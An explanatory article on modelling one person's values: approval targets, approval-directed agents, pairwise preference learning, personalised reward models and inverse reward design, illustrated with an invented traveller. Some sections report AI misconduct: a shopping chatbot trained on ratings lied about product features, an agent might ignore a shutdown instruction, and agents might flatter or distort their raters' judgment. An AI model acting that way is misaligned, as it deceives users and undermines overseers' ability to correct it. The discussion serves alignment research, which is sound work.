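# Personal value models: predicting what a person would approve, and how the predictions fail

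## What a personal value model predicts

A personal value model is a model of one person's judgments, which a system uses to predict what that person would choose, approve or refuse. The simplest is a short list of weights, such as how many euros an hour of travel is worth to someone, and the most elaborate is a language model that draws on a long interview with the person. Developers want such models because an assistant that acts for people cannot stop to ask about everything. Doubts about them include how accurate they are, which of a person's judgments a system ought to predict, and whether preferences (rankings of one option above another) adequately reflect what the person cares about.

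For example, an invented traveller named Ana lives in Berlin, has to give a talk in Vienna, and uses a software assistant that books her trips. A decision about the Vienna trip goes through four steps: evidence, model, prediction, and action.

The assistant fits a model with two weights, one for fare and one for travel time, to Ana's last forty bookings. In these, Ana behaves as if each hour of travel added €20 to the fare. A connecting flight through Munich costs €90 and takes four hours, so the model scores it at 90 + 80 = 170. A direct flight costs €160 and takes an hour and a half, so it scores 190. A night train costs €130 and takes twelve hours, so it scores 370. The model predicts with 75 per cent probability that Ana would take the connecting flight, because she has chosen the lower-scoring option three times in four when the gap was about this size. The assistant must still decide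 whether to buy the ticket, hold it, ask Ana, or do nothing.

Each step can fail separately. None of the forty bookings was a night train, so the model treats hours Ana would spend asleep on one as if she would spend them in a departure lounge. Even if the model correctly predicts her pick, she may not have given the assistant permission to spend her money.

### Four targets

"What Ana would want" can mean at least four things, and for the Vienna trip they have four different answers.

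| Target | Question | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | What would she pick now, from the options on the screen? | The connecting flight |
| Approval in hindsight | What would she approve once she saw the result? | The direct flight |
| Reflective endorsement | What would she stand by after thinking it through? | The night train |
| Consent | Would she permit the assistant to buy? | No, whatever the ticket |

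Choice and hindsight part ways here because of a belief, with no change in what Ana cares about. Suppose that missing the connection would cost her €300, since she would miss her talk. The booking page describes the change in Munich as easy, and Ana puts the risk at 2 per cent. The connecting flight then costs her 170 + 6 = 176, and it beats the direct one at 190. If the true risk is 15 per cent, the figure is 170 + 45 = 215, and the direct flight wins. (A yes-or-no verdict afterwards would mislead, since on 85 days in 100 the connection holds and she is pleased with her cheap ticket. The model has to predict how much she would approve, so that the missed talk counts at its full weight.)

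Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this gap by training a shopping chatbot on ratings that customers gave at the end of the conversation, before they found out what they had bought. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features and saw the prices only in some versions of the test. The researchers scored the real result separately: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked what the customer needed, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying €500 where €400 would have done scored 0.8. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the real score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the researchers instead showed raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating, the real score rose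 and ended above zero. A language model simulated the customers and raters in the main experiments, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is in people, though a study with human participants also favoured the method that used simulated outcomes.

Reflective endorsement differs from both. Ana has decided to fly less, and if she thought about the trip for an afternoon, she would find that the night train gets her there rested and lets her keep her resolution. She doesn't think about it for that long when she is looking at three prices on a screen. Philosophers have older terms for this contrast, revealed and ideal preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes revealed preferences as those that people's actual choices show, and ideal preferences as those they would have if they were rational and informed.

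Consent is different because it is an act, not an opinion about tickets. Ana has told the assistant to show her every purchase before it pays, so she has not consented to it buying even the ticket she would have picked herself. A model can predict whether she would say yes, but whether that prediction could ever substitute for her saying it is a separate dispute.

There is also more evidence about some of these targets than others. Every booking records a choice. Measuring approval in hindsight requires a follow-up question after the trip, which few systems include. Reflection is mostly unobserved, if it happens at all, and consent is observed only when somebody asks for it. This makes it tempting to fit a model to choices and then treat its output as a prediction of one of the other three targets.

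### Approval-directed agents

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made reflective endorsement the target in a proposal he first published in December 2014. He suggested that a machine could work without a goal by taking, at each step, the action its overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. He called such machines approval-directed agents. His later essay *Abstract approval-direction* defines V(a) as how good the human operator would judge action a to be, upon reflection, and the agent picks the action with the highest V. A goal-directed agent instead has a utility function U that scores outcomes, and it picks the action it expects to lead to the best-scoring outcome.

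Christiano preferred V partly because it requires much less of the judge. To score a whole future, a person might have to evaluate billions of years and ways of life very strange to her, and she would first need to become a different and much wiser person. To score an action well enough to guide the machine, she needs to know only what the machine knows. In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond, and the overseer can guide the machine without finding out which. If she has at least the machine's evidence and thinks for at least as long, her judgment about which box is the better bet guides the machine as well as the truth would. People could carry out this more modest kind of reflection with the help of AI systems, and their answers could serve as training data.

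He also expected errors to do less harm. A machine with the goal of serving its user may ignore an instruction to switch off if it calculates that staying on would serve her better. An approval-directed machine switches off if she would rate that highest. In Ana's case, an assistant with the goal of getting her to Vienna as cheaply as possible has a reason to cancel her dentist's appointment so that she can take a cheaper departure. An approval-directed assistant would predict that she'd rate the cancellation poorly and leave the appointment alone, even without a rule about dentist's appointments.

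One objection is that an agent seeking high ratings will manipulate the judge, since flattery may raise ratings more easily than good service does. Christiano answered that the agent should compare actions by the judge's ratings, ignoring any change an action makes to the judge. His numerical example can be adapted to Ana. Suppose that a flattering message raises every rating she gives by 0.2, but that in any mood she rates plain booking 0.1 above flattery. In her ordinary mood she rates booking 0.6 and flattery 0.5; when flattered, she rates them 0.8 and 0.7. An agent that maximizes the rating she gives afterwards gets 0.7 for flattering and 0.6 for booking, so it flatters. An approval-directed agent compares both actions within the same mood, so it chooses booking whichever mood it uses.

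This seems right as a point about the definition, but it gives less protection to any system that could be built. Christiano acknowledged in *Abstract approval-direction* that a system that learns from people's actual ratings has an incentive to propose actions that distort a person's judgment when she merely looks at them. He noted that some researchers thought this fatal to the approach. A 2026 reassessment, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, rejects the algorithms Christiano had in mind but keeps the underlying idea, and names two remaining problems. First, a machine may need billions of verdicts, so a learned substitute, in effect a personal value model, has to replace the human judge, and its verdicts may differ from the person's. Second, the substitute knows only about as much as the person does, which is a problem when the plan under review uses concepts she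 has never met.

Some more recent training research also uses approval of single steps. David Lindner, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025), described a method that gives an AI system two rewards at each step, one for how well the task went and one for how much sense humans think the step makes in the long run.

### Preferences as a thin record

Whichever target a system uses, its evidence is usually a set of rankings. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rankings leave out too much to build on. Philosophers call a concept thin if it only evaluates, like "better", and thick if it also describes, like "honest" or "cruel". Preference is a very thin concept. It orders two options without giving the reasons, and the ordering may stand for a disposition to choose, a feeling of liking or a considered judgment. Without the reasons, we can't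 tell how the ordering extends to a new case. Ana's bookings show that she takes the cheaper flight. If she does this to save for a flat, she will take the more expensive one when her employer pays, but if she thinks comfort is a waste, she will still take the cheaper one.

They also claim that people often construct a preference on the spot. They propose a rough sequence in which a person evaluates the options under several distinct values, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she cannot weigh them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. A person may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equal. If a form makes her tick one box, it will still record a ranking. The problem seems to be practical as well as philosophical.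 Li cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants chose in patterns that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that training on human feedback treats deep moral commitments and passing tastes alike, so Ana's resolution to fly less would count as the same kind of preference as her liking for window seats. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, with no agreement on which layer has authority, and adds that a system can satisfy preferences by shaping them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that current methods treat preferences as homogeneous and static. A model of one person avoids at least the first problem, since it does not average that person's preferences with anyone else's, but it may not keep up as the person changes.

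Defenders of preference learning have a substantial reply, and much of it comes from the critics' own text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a single score from preferences can be appropriate in narrow settings, such as travel planning, where there are no sharp dilemmas and people already know how to trade one value against another. They also discuss aiming at informed preferences, meaning what a person would prefer if she knew more, which would deal with the connection in Munich. And their alternative still needs something like a personal value model. They want a general assistant to follow a standard of good assistance, under which it does not presume certainty about the person or pretend to know the better option when a choice is hard. They say that such an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. It would use those preferences as evidence rather than maximise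 them.

The defence works for booking flights, but it gets weaker the less a question resembles the cases the model was fitted to. Ana's choices of forty tickets help predict her choice of the forty-first, but they are little evidence of whether she should take a job in Vienna. The model will score the job anyway unless someone has built it not to. Appealing to informed preferences does not justify the larger ambition either, because some of a person's values change without the person learning anything.

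### How to measure such a model

Held-out accuracy is the share of a person's judgments that a model predicts correctly, counting only judgments its builders did not fit it to. Suppose Ana has answered 100 questions of the form "would you take this flight?" The builders fit the model to 80 of her answers and hide the other 20. If the model predicts 17 of the hidden answers correctly, its held-out accuracy is 85 per cent. The 80 answers don't count because a model could score well on them by memorising them.

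Whether 85 per cent is a good score depends on the base rate, which is how common an answer is before one knows anything about the case or the person. If travellers in general refuse four offers in five, and Ana refuses 16 of the hidden 20, always predicting "no" scores 80 per cent without using any information about her. The model gets only one more of the 20 answers right. With so few questions, luck alone typically moves the score by about eight percentage points either way, so this test cannot show that the model has learned anything about Ana in particular.

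A model is calibrated if its predictions come true as often as their stated probabilities imply. If a calibrated model puts the chance of Ana's approval at 90 per cent on 50 occasions, she approves on about 45 of them. If she approves on only 35, the true rate is 70 per cent, and an assistant that buys whenever the model's figure exceeds 85 per cent is buying too often. However, calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If people accept 20 per cent of the time, a model that predicts 20 per cent in every case can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an assistant choose between flights.

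Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. If Ana answers 40 questions twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 34, her consistency is 85 per cent. Researchers sometimes divide a model's accuracy by this figure, so a model that predicts Ana's answers with 68 per cent accuracy scores 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80. This is a fair adjustment for people who change their answers, but a model's accuracy can exceed the person's consistency. If Ana gives her usual answer to every yes-or-no question nine times in ten, independently each time, two of her answers to the same question agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that always predicts her usual answer is right 90 per cent of the time, so a model with 82 per cent accuracy would score 1.0 but could still improve by eight percentage points.

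## Learning one person's preferences from comparisons

The most common way to learn someone's preferences is to show her two options, record which one she picks, and repeat. The standard method for turning the picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

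P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent.

Suppose Ana is flying from Los Angeles to New York. Her assistant's model gives each dollar of fare a weight of −0.02 and each hour of travel a weight of −0.5. A nonstop flight for $300 takes 5 hours and scores −6 − 2.5 = −8.5. A connecting flight for $220 takes 9 hours and scores −4.4 − 4.5 = −8.9. The difference is 0.4, so the model predicts a 0.60 probability that she takes the nonstop.

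The ratio of the weights gives Ana's trade-off between time and money. She would pay 0.5 / 0.02 = $25 to save an hour. The larger the weights, the more consistently her choices follow that trade-off. If both weights were 2.75 times as large, she would still pay $25 to save an hour, but the difference between the flights' scores would be 1.1, and the predicted chance that she picks the higher-scoring flight would be 75 per cent.

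A program fits the weights by adjusting them to make Ana's actual picks as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each pick is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.51 if Ana takes the nonstop and 0.91 if she takes the connecting flight, so picks the model rated less probable move the weights more.

Flights have a fare and a duration, but a chatbot's answer has no such obvious features to weight. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. The formula and the penalty stay the same.

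### Why one reward model is not enough

Developers usually train a single reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons. If one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse, the model learns to give the two answers about the same score, which serves neither user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues describe this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

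Uneven splits are arguably worse. If 70 per cent of users prefer the formal answer, the best single score difference between the two answers is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. A system that picks the higher-scoring answer will be formal with everyone, and wrong for three users in ten. More data from the same population doesn't help, because the Bradley-Terry model fits one ranking for all users and treats departures from it as noise.

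Fitting a separate model to each person is difficult because most people provide very few comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbot answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the users whom Lee and colleagues studied had 5.7 conversations on average. Researchers can pay people to make far more comparisons than most would make to set up an assistant. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 participants each judged the same 600 pairs of app screens and could spread the work over several sessions to limit fatigue.

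### Borrowing from other people

The main remedies learn most of the model from everybody and only a few numbers from each person.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small set of shared scoring functions and describe each user by the weight she puts on each. Suppose that one function rewards short itineraries and another rewards detailed ones. A brief itinerary gets 1.5 from the first function and 0.2 from the second, and a long one gets 0.3 and 1.6. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the brief itinerary scores 1.24 for her and the long one 0.56, so the model predicts with 66 per cent probability that she prefers the brief one. For a colleague with the weights reversed, the figure is 29 per cent. (In practice nobody decides what the functions measure. The program finds whatever set best fits all the users' comparisons.)

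For a new user, the program keeps the shared functions fixed and adjusts only her weights to fit her few answers. This may mean fitting eight numbers, whereas a scoring rule built from scratch on the same network's internal representation would need about four thousand.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each user as a point in a shared space. The model places answers in the same space and predicts that a user will prefer whichever answer is closer to her point. To reduce the data needed from each user, it builds every user's point as a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. If one prototype is at 0 on a line from terse to chatty and another is at 10, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is at 3, so the model predicts that she'll prefer an answer at 4 to one at 1. For a new user, the model again has to learn only a set of weights, though it cannot represent someone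 whose taste lies beyond the prototypes, such as at 12. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that with enough other users, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes, not with the size of the underlying representation.

Chen and colleagues' largest gain came in a test with artificial tastes, where the dataset's labels made a majority of users prefer the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With ten comparisons from each new user, the model predicted 91.6 per cent of those users' other choices, against about 55 per cent for earlier methods. On a dataset of people's real choices between images, the method beat the previous best even with a single prototype, which treats everyone alike. Chen and colleagues suspect that the way researchers collect such data, including strict instructions to raters, had removed much of the disagreement.

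A few answers also leave a lot of uncertainty about a person, which a single set of weights doesn't show. Variational methods therefore describe a user by a probability distribution over the kinds of user she might be. In an early version, variational preference learning, a neural network takes a user's comparisons and outputs this distribution. Lee and colleagues add shared scoring functions. Their network estimates the user separately from each comparison, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If one comparison puts Ana at 0.2 on some dimension with a variance of 1, and another puts her at 0.8 with a variance of 0.25, the second counts four times as much. The combined estimate is (0.2 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.68, with a variance of 0.2. Each scoring function also has its own distribution, and the functions whose distributions are closest to Ana's get more weight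 for her.

When the functions that matter to a user disagree about two answers, the method moves its prediction towards 50 per cent. It divides the average score difference by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the differences across functions. With an average difference of 0.4 and a variance of 4, the prediction is 56 per cent instead of 60. The method needs no fitting for new users, because the network computes their weights in one pass.

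On PRISM's real users, this method predicted 61.8 per cent of choices correctly, against 60.1 per cent for a single shared reward model, 60.8 for PAL and 60.0 for LoRe. Some of the small gain may come from the training method rather than personal information, because accuracy fell to 58.2 per cent, below the shared model, when Lee and colleagues replaced their training penalty with the ordinary Bradley-Terry one. Calibration improved more clearly, with the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies shrinking from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

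### Removing the personal part

To find out how much a model's personal part contributes, one can delete it and see whether the predictions get worse. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a method that allows this. Like LoRe, it learns shared scoring functions, but it splits each user's weights into two parts:

user's weights = population term + personal term

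The population term is the same for everyone. If travellers in general have a weight of −0.8 per hour and Ana's personal term is +0.3, her weight is −0.5. The method also allows negative weights, so one user can penalise what another rewards. LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so it needs two opposite functions to represent the same disagreement.

The researchers applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. They used 1,029 people from PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each, and 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, with at least 50 comparisons each and a median of 225. An existing reward model turned each answer into 4,096 numbers, and the method learned its scoring functions using these numbers as input. The researchers held out whole conversation turns so that comparisons from one turn could not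 appear in both the training and the test data.

On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64 per cent of held-out choices, and the new method about 67 per cent. Removing every personal term lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points (±0.19), which is indistinguishable from zero, so the whole improvement came from the population term. Similarly, on PRISM, a user's own scoring rule predicted her choices no better than a rule fitted to another user.

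Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method's penalty on large personal terms had shrunk those terms too far, and got the same result at every penalty they tried, including none. They also checked whether too little data was the cause, and found no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

They then fitted the shared parts of the model on 140 users and adapted it to 60 new ones. Developers most hope to personalise from a few answers when users are new.

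| Comparisons per new user | Population term only | With a fitted personal term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 points (±1.3) |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 points (±1.0) |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 points (±0.4) |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 points (±0.3) |

With five comparisons, the personal term seems to have fitted noise in the answers. The margin of error there includes zero, so the evidence of harm is weak, but there is no sign of a benefit at any size.

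A null result like this might only mean that the method can't detect personal tastes. To test that, the researchers invented 60 users, each with a few likes and dislikes among ten qualities of an answer, and had all of them judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. In 37 per cent of the distinct pairs, at least two users preferred different responses. In one run, a single shared rule predicted 52 per cent of choices, while each user's own rule predicted 91 per cent. Over four runs, a user's own rule was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

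In another control, they used PRISM's real answers but altered the numbers representing those answers so that two groups of users had opposite tastes along one direction. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54 per cent without the planted tastes to 83 per cent with them. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a taste of that kind.

These controls are good evidence that the method would have found strong personal tastes in the form it looks for. They don't establish how weak a taste it could detect, because even the weakest planted signal on PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between two answers. Eldagla and colleagues say the controls do not rule out individual preferences that are weaker or that the network encodes differently, and that their null result concerns what their method can recover from these data with this representation. They used only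 two datasets and one underlying reward model. Even among the invented users, the method matched only about half to their own planted tastes.

Eldagla and colleagues' work also lowers confidence in earlier successes. LoRe's released code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a program could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. With the formatting corrected, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent. Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, report that this bug affected the published accuracies.

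### Evidence that personal information helps

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found a modest benefit from giving a language model some of a real person's past judgments and asking it to predict others. With eight examples, the model correctly predicted 50.1 per cent of a person's harmlessness labels and 52.5 per cent of her helpfulness labels. When the examples came from a different person, the figures were 46.0 and 48.3 per cent, so the advantage of about four points seems to be specific to the person. With one example, there was no advantage on harmlessness.

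Across all the versions tested, the method averaged 49.0 per cent on harmlessness, slightly below the 50.2 per cent that guessing each person's most common label would have scored. On helpfulness it averaged 52.7 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for such guessing. The majority verdict of the three people who judged each item matched an individual's label in 77 to 80 per cent of cases, but this overstates how well other people's opinions predict that person's, because the majority includes their own vote.

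*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) also reports success with real participants, who compared a few pairs of answers about food or a few pairs of images before the system chose an answer or image for them. Across 120 sessions per setting, its method consistently beat a baseline given the same number of comparisons, and the lead grew with more comparisons. Since both methods had this information, the result is mainly evidence about how to use a few comparisons well.

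Other work suggests that predicting a person's preferences requires personal information, but doesn't show that a system can learn it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters gave both answers high marks for general quality, but on the user's criteria they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Without information about the user, no reward model picked the right answer more than 75.9 per cent of the time. A language model given the true criteria was right 98 to 99 per cent of the time.

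This shows that the missing information exists and would settle the choice. It is weaker evidence of what personalisation can achieve, because the answers were written from the same criteria that raised the score. The criteria are also specific to the question. A list of what Ana wants to know about a particular visa is more like an instruction than a lasting taste that could be inferred from her old comparisons. When the researchers gave standard reward models the user's raw history instead, accuracy usually fell. It recovered, and often rose above the starting point, when a separate model first used the history to guess the criteria for the question.

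Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, traced how personal information is used throughout a system, using 550 conversations from 50 real users. Language models listed facts about each user, and annotators questioned or rejected far more of the facts drawn from real conversations than from synthetic ones. More than half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as inferring that someone is learning French because she once asked for a translation. When asked which facts should affect the answer to a new question, each annotator marked about 20 per cent, while the language models marked 40 to 60 per cent.

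Even when the models received only facts that annotators had judged relevant, the annotators rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers as no better than generic ones. Reward models trained on these ratings correlated with them at only about 0.3, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33, so there may not have been much agreement to learn. More importantly, the annotators were strangers to the users. They could notice an intrusive or irrelevant remark, but they couldn't say whether the user herself would have liked the answer. The study is therefore good evidence that systems handle personal information clumsily, but weak evidence about whether handling it well would help.

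### Why the findings differ

Scarce data explains only some of the disagreement. A model fitted to a few comparisons can easily be wrong about a new user, but Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit even for people with 250 comparisons, while 15 were enough to recover a strong planted taste. How much data a model needs depends on how strongly people disagree about the options.

The type of question probably matters more. When people compare chatbot answers, nearly everyone shares many of the same criteria, such as whether an answer is correct and easy to read. A population model captures these shared criteria, and in Eldagla and colleagues' test it worked about as well for new users as for those who had supplied the data. Personal terms can add more when the options force a trade-off that people would make differently. The planted tests and Personalized RewardBench consist largely of such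 cases. In Personalized RewardBench, both answers are good in general, but only one suits the user.

Simulated people are also much easier to predict than real ones, because they apply the same rule every time. Lee and colleagues' method scored 95.3 per cent on the simulated users of PersonalLLM and 61.8 per cent on the real users of PRISM. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* found a similar but smaller gap among human participants, whose preferences were easier to satisfy when they played an assigned character than when they followed their own tastes. Unless we know how often real users would repeat their own answers, we can't tell how much of the remaining error any model could remove.

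Measuring accuracy may also hide some benefits of personal terms. In the example with a population weight of −0.8 per hour, removing Ana's personal term raises the predicted probability that she takes the nonstop from 60 to 83 per cent. Both versions predict the nonstop, so accuracy doesn't change, but an assistant that buys without asking when the probability is above 80 per cent would now buy the ticket. Eldagla and colleagues' null result is for accuracy, so personal terms might still improve the probabilities. Lee and colleagues' results give some reason to think they might, though again their training method could explain the results.

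Ana's bookings look like a favourable case for learning personal weights. Fares and hours conflict in many of her choices, travellers plausibly differ in how they weigh the two, and the model needs only two weights. But none of these studies tested travel bookings, so her assistant's developers should check. They could predict her held-out bookings with her own weights, the population's, and those of another traveller picked at random. If hers don't predict best, the assistant should use the population's weights and not present its guesses as knowledge of Ana. Even if hers do predict best, they may fail when the assistant searches thousands of itineraries for the highest score, which is a harder test than choosing between two.

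## Inferring wishes from instructions and behaviour

Comparing flights takes up Ana's time, but her assistant also gets evidence from her instructions and from its record of what she does, and this takes her no extra time. It has to interpret both, because an instruction leaves out whatever she didn't think of and an action may be a mistake.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for interpreting behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. If Ana always reaches the airport three hours early, a large penalty for missing a flight explains this better than a small one.

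To work backwards in this way, a program needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common ones. The strictest assumes that a person always takes a best action. Boltzmann rationality allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

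The value includes rewards the person can expect later, and β sets how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random. With only two options, the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model, so the method extends comparison models to sequences of actions. The remaining model, maximal causal entropy, treats a person as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness in her actions.

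### An instruction as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to objectives that people write down. They consider a designer who writes a reward function for a robot, checks that it works in a few training situations, and then sends the robot somewhere new. Their method treats what she wrote as a proxy objective, and as evidence about the true one. It assumes that she is more likely to state an objective the better the resulting behaviour would be, by her true standards, in the situations she had in mind:

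P(stated | true) is proportional to exp(β × V(stated, true))

V is the average value, measured by the true objective, of what the robot would do in the training situations if it pursued the stated one. Here β describes how good the designer is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true objective:

P(true | stated) is proportional to P(true) × exp(β × V(stated, true)) / Z(true)

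The normalising term Z(true) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every objective the designer could have stated. It stops the method from favouring candidates under which everything has a high value. Suppose Ana could have said "cheapest" or "fastest", she said "cheapest", and β is 1. If she cares about money, the flight picked by "cheapest" is worth 2 to her and the flight picked by "fastest" is worth 0. If she is happy with any flight, both are worth 5. Without Z, the second explanation would score about 20 times higher, since exp(5) is 148 and exp(2) is 7.4. With Z, the probability that she would say "cheapest" is 7.4 / (7.4 + 1) = 0.88 if she cares about money and 0.5 if she is happy with any flight.

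Z takes a lot of computation, because for each objective the program has to work out what the robot would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of objectives. The other works out how the robot would behave in training under the stated objective, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

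Now suppose Ana said "book the cheapest flight" when every fare on the screen was refundable. A month later, the cheapest refundable fare is $300 and a non-refundable one costs $240. The assistant assigns equal probability to her disliking a non-refundable fare by $0, $100 or $400. This dislike didn't affect the value of any flight available to her when she spoke, so V and Z are the same for all three amounts, and each amount keeps its probability of one third. Compared with the refundable ticket, the non-refundable one is worth $60 more, $40 less or $340 less to her. That averages about $107 less, but an assistant that took her words literally would still buy it.

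Ana's request for the "cheapest flight" would be stronger evidence that she doesn't much mind a non-refundable ticket if she had seen both kinds of fare. Suppose the $60 discount was already on the screen, she could have said "cheapest refundable flight" instead, and β is 0.01 per dollar. The probability of her saying "cheapest flight" is then 65 per cent if her dislike of a non-refundable ticket is $0, 40 per cent if it is $100, and 3 per cent if it is $400. After she says it, the three amounts have probabilities of 60, 37 and 3 per cent, and the non-refundable ticket has an expected value of about +$11. Listeners make a similar inference when they take "Some of the apples are red" to suggest that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would normally say so. But if Ana had no reason to mention refunds, her silence about them isn't evidence of what she wants.

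The method doesn't supply the starting probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them. If the assistant had initially assigned a probability of 90 per cent to $0 and 5 per cent to each of the other amounts, the non-refundable ticket would have an expected value of +$35 after her original instruction was taken into account.

### Planning for the worst case

An assistant that maximises expected value uses only the average of the candidate amounts. The average was enough to protect Ana because none of the three amounts implied that she liked non-refundable fares. If the assistant had thought she was equally likely to like or dislike them by the same amount, the average would have been zero and it would have bought the cheaper ticket.

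Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning. Their robot drew a sample of candidate objectives from the posterior, scored each route under all of them, and took the route whose worst score was highest. With the refundable ticket's score set at 0, the worst score for Ana's non-refundable ticket is −340, so the assistant buys the refundable one. It would do the same if it gave the $400 dislike a probability of only 5 per cent, as long as the sample included that dislike.

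This rule needs a sensible reference point. If the non-refundable ticket scores 0 instead, the refundable one scores −60, 40 or 340. Its worst score, −60, is below 0, so the assistant buys the non-refundable ticket. The rule picks whichever ticket is set to 0 unless the other scores higher under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the typical features of what the robot would have done in training. For Ana, that would be a refundable ticket.

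The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off grass and lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not considered, and they measured how often the robot entered it.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. Any weight on that indicator would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the stated weight was no evidence of whether the designer wanted the robot to avoid lava. A robot that followed the stated weights literally could drive through lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it. In another version, two sensors agreed about all the training terrain, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The stated objective might have relied on either sensor, so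 the robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors identified.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and received 50 noisy numbers for each square. The designer's objective gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers used examples of those three terrains to fit a simple score to the raw numbers, the results were much like those of the simplest version. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since it could label lava as the target before the robot planned its route.

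This is good evidence that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but little evidence about how people give instructions, because the designer was simulated too, and in the simpler versions the program picked the stated objective at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot planning for the worst case avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Similarly, Ana's assistant might turn down a free upgrade of a kind she had never been offered. The researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this problem.

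### Choosing what to ask

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose those questions. Its example is a flight-booking assistant, with made-up prices. The user, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the assistant's objective until it picks her favourite flight from a list, a $7 nonstop, and then stops without having said anything about overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design can't infer that preference, because it learns only that the $7 flight was the best one available.

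In the active method, Alice chooses between two objectives that both ignore layovers. One would lead to an overnight flight for $6 and the other to a daytime flight for $8. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she cares more about avoiding an overnight flight than about saving $2.

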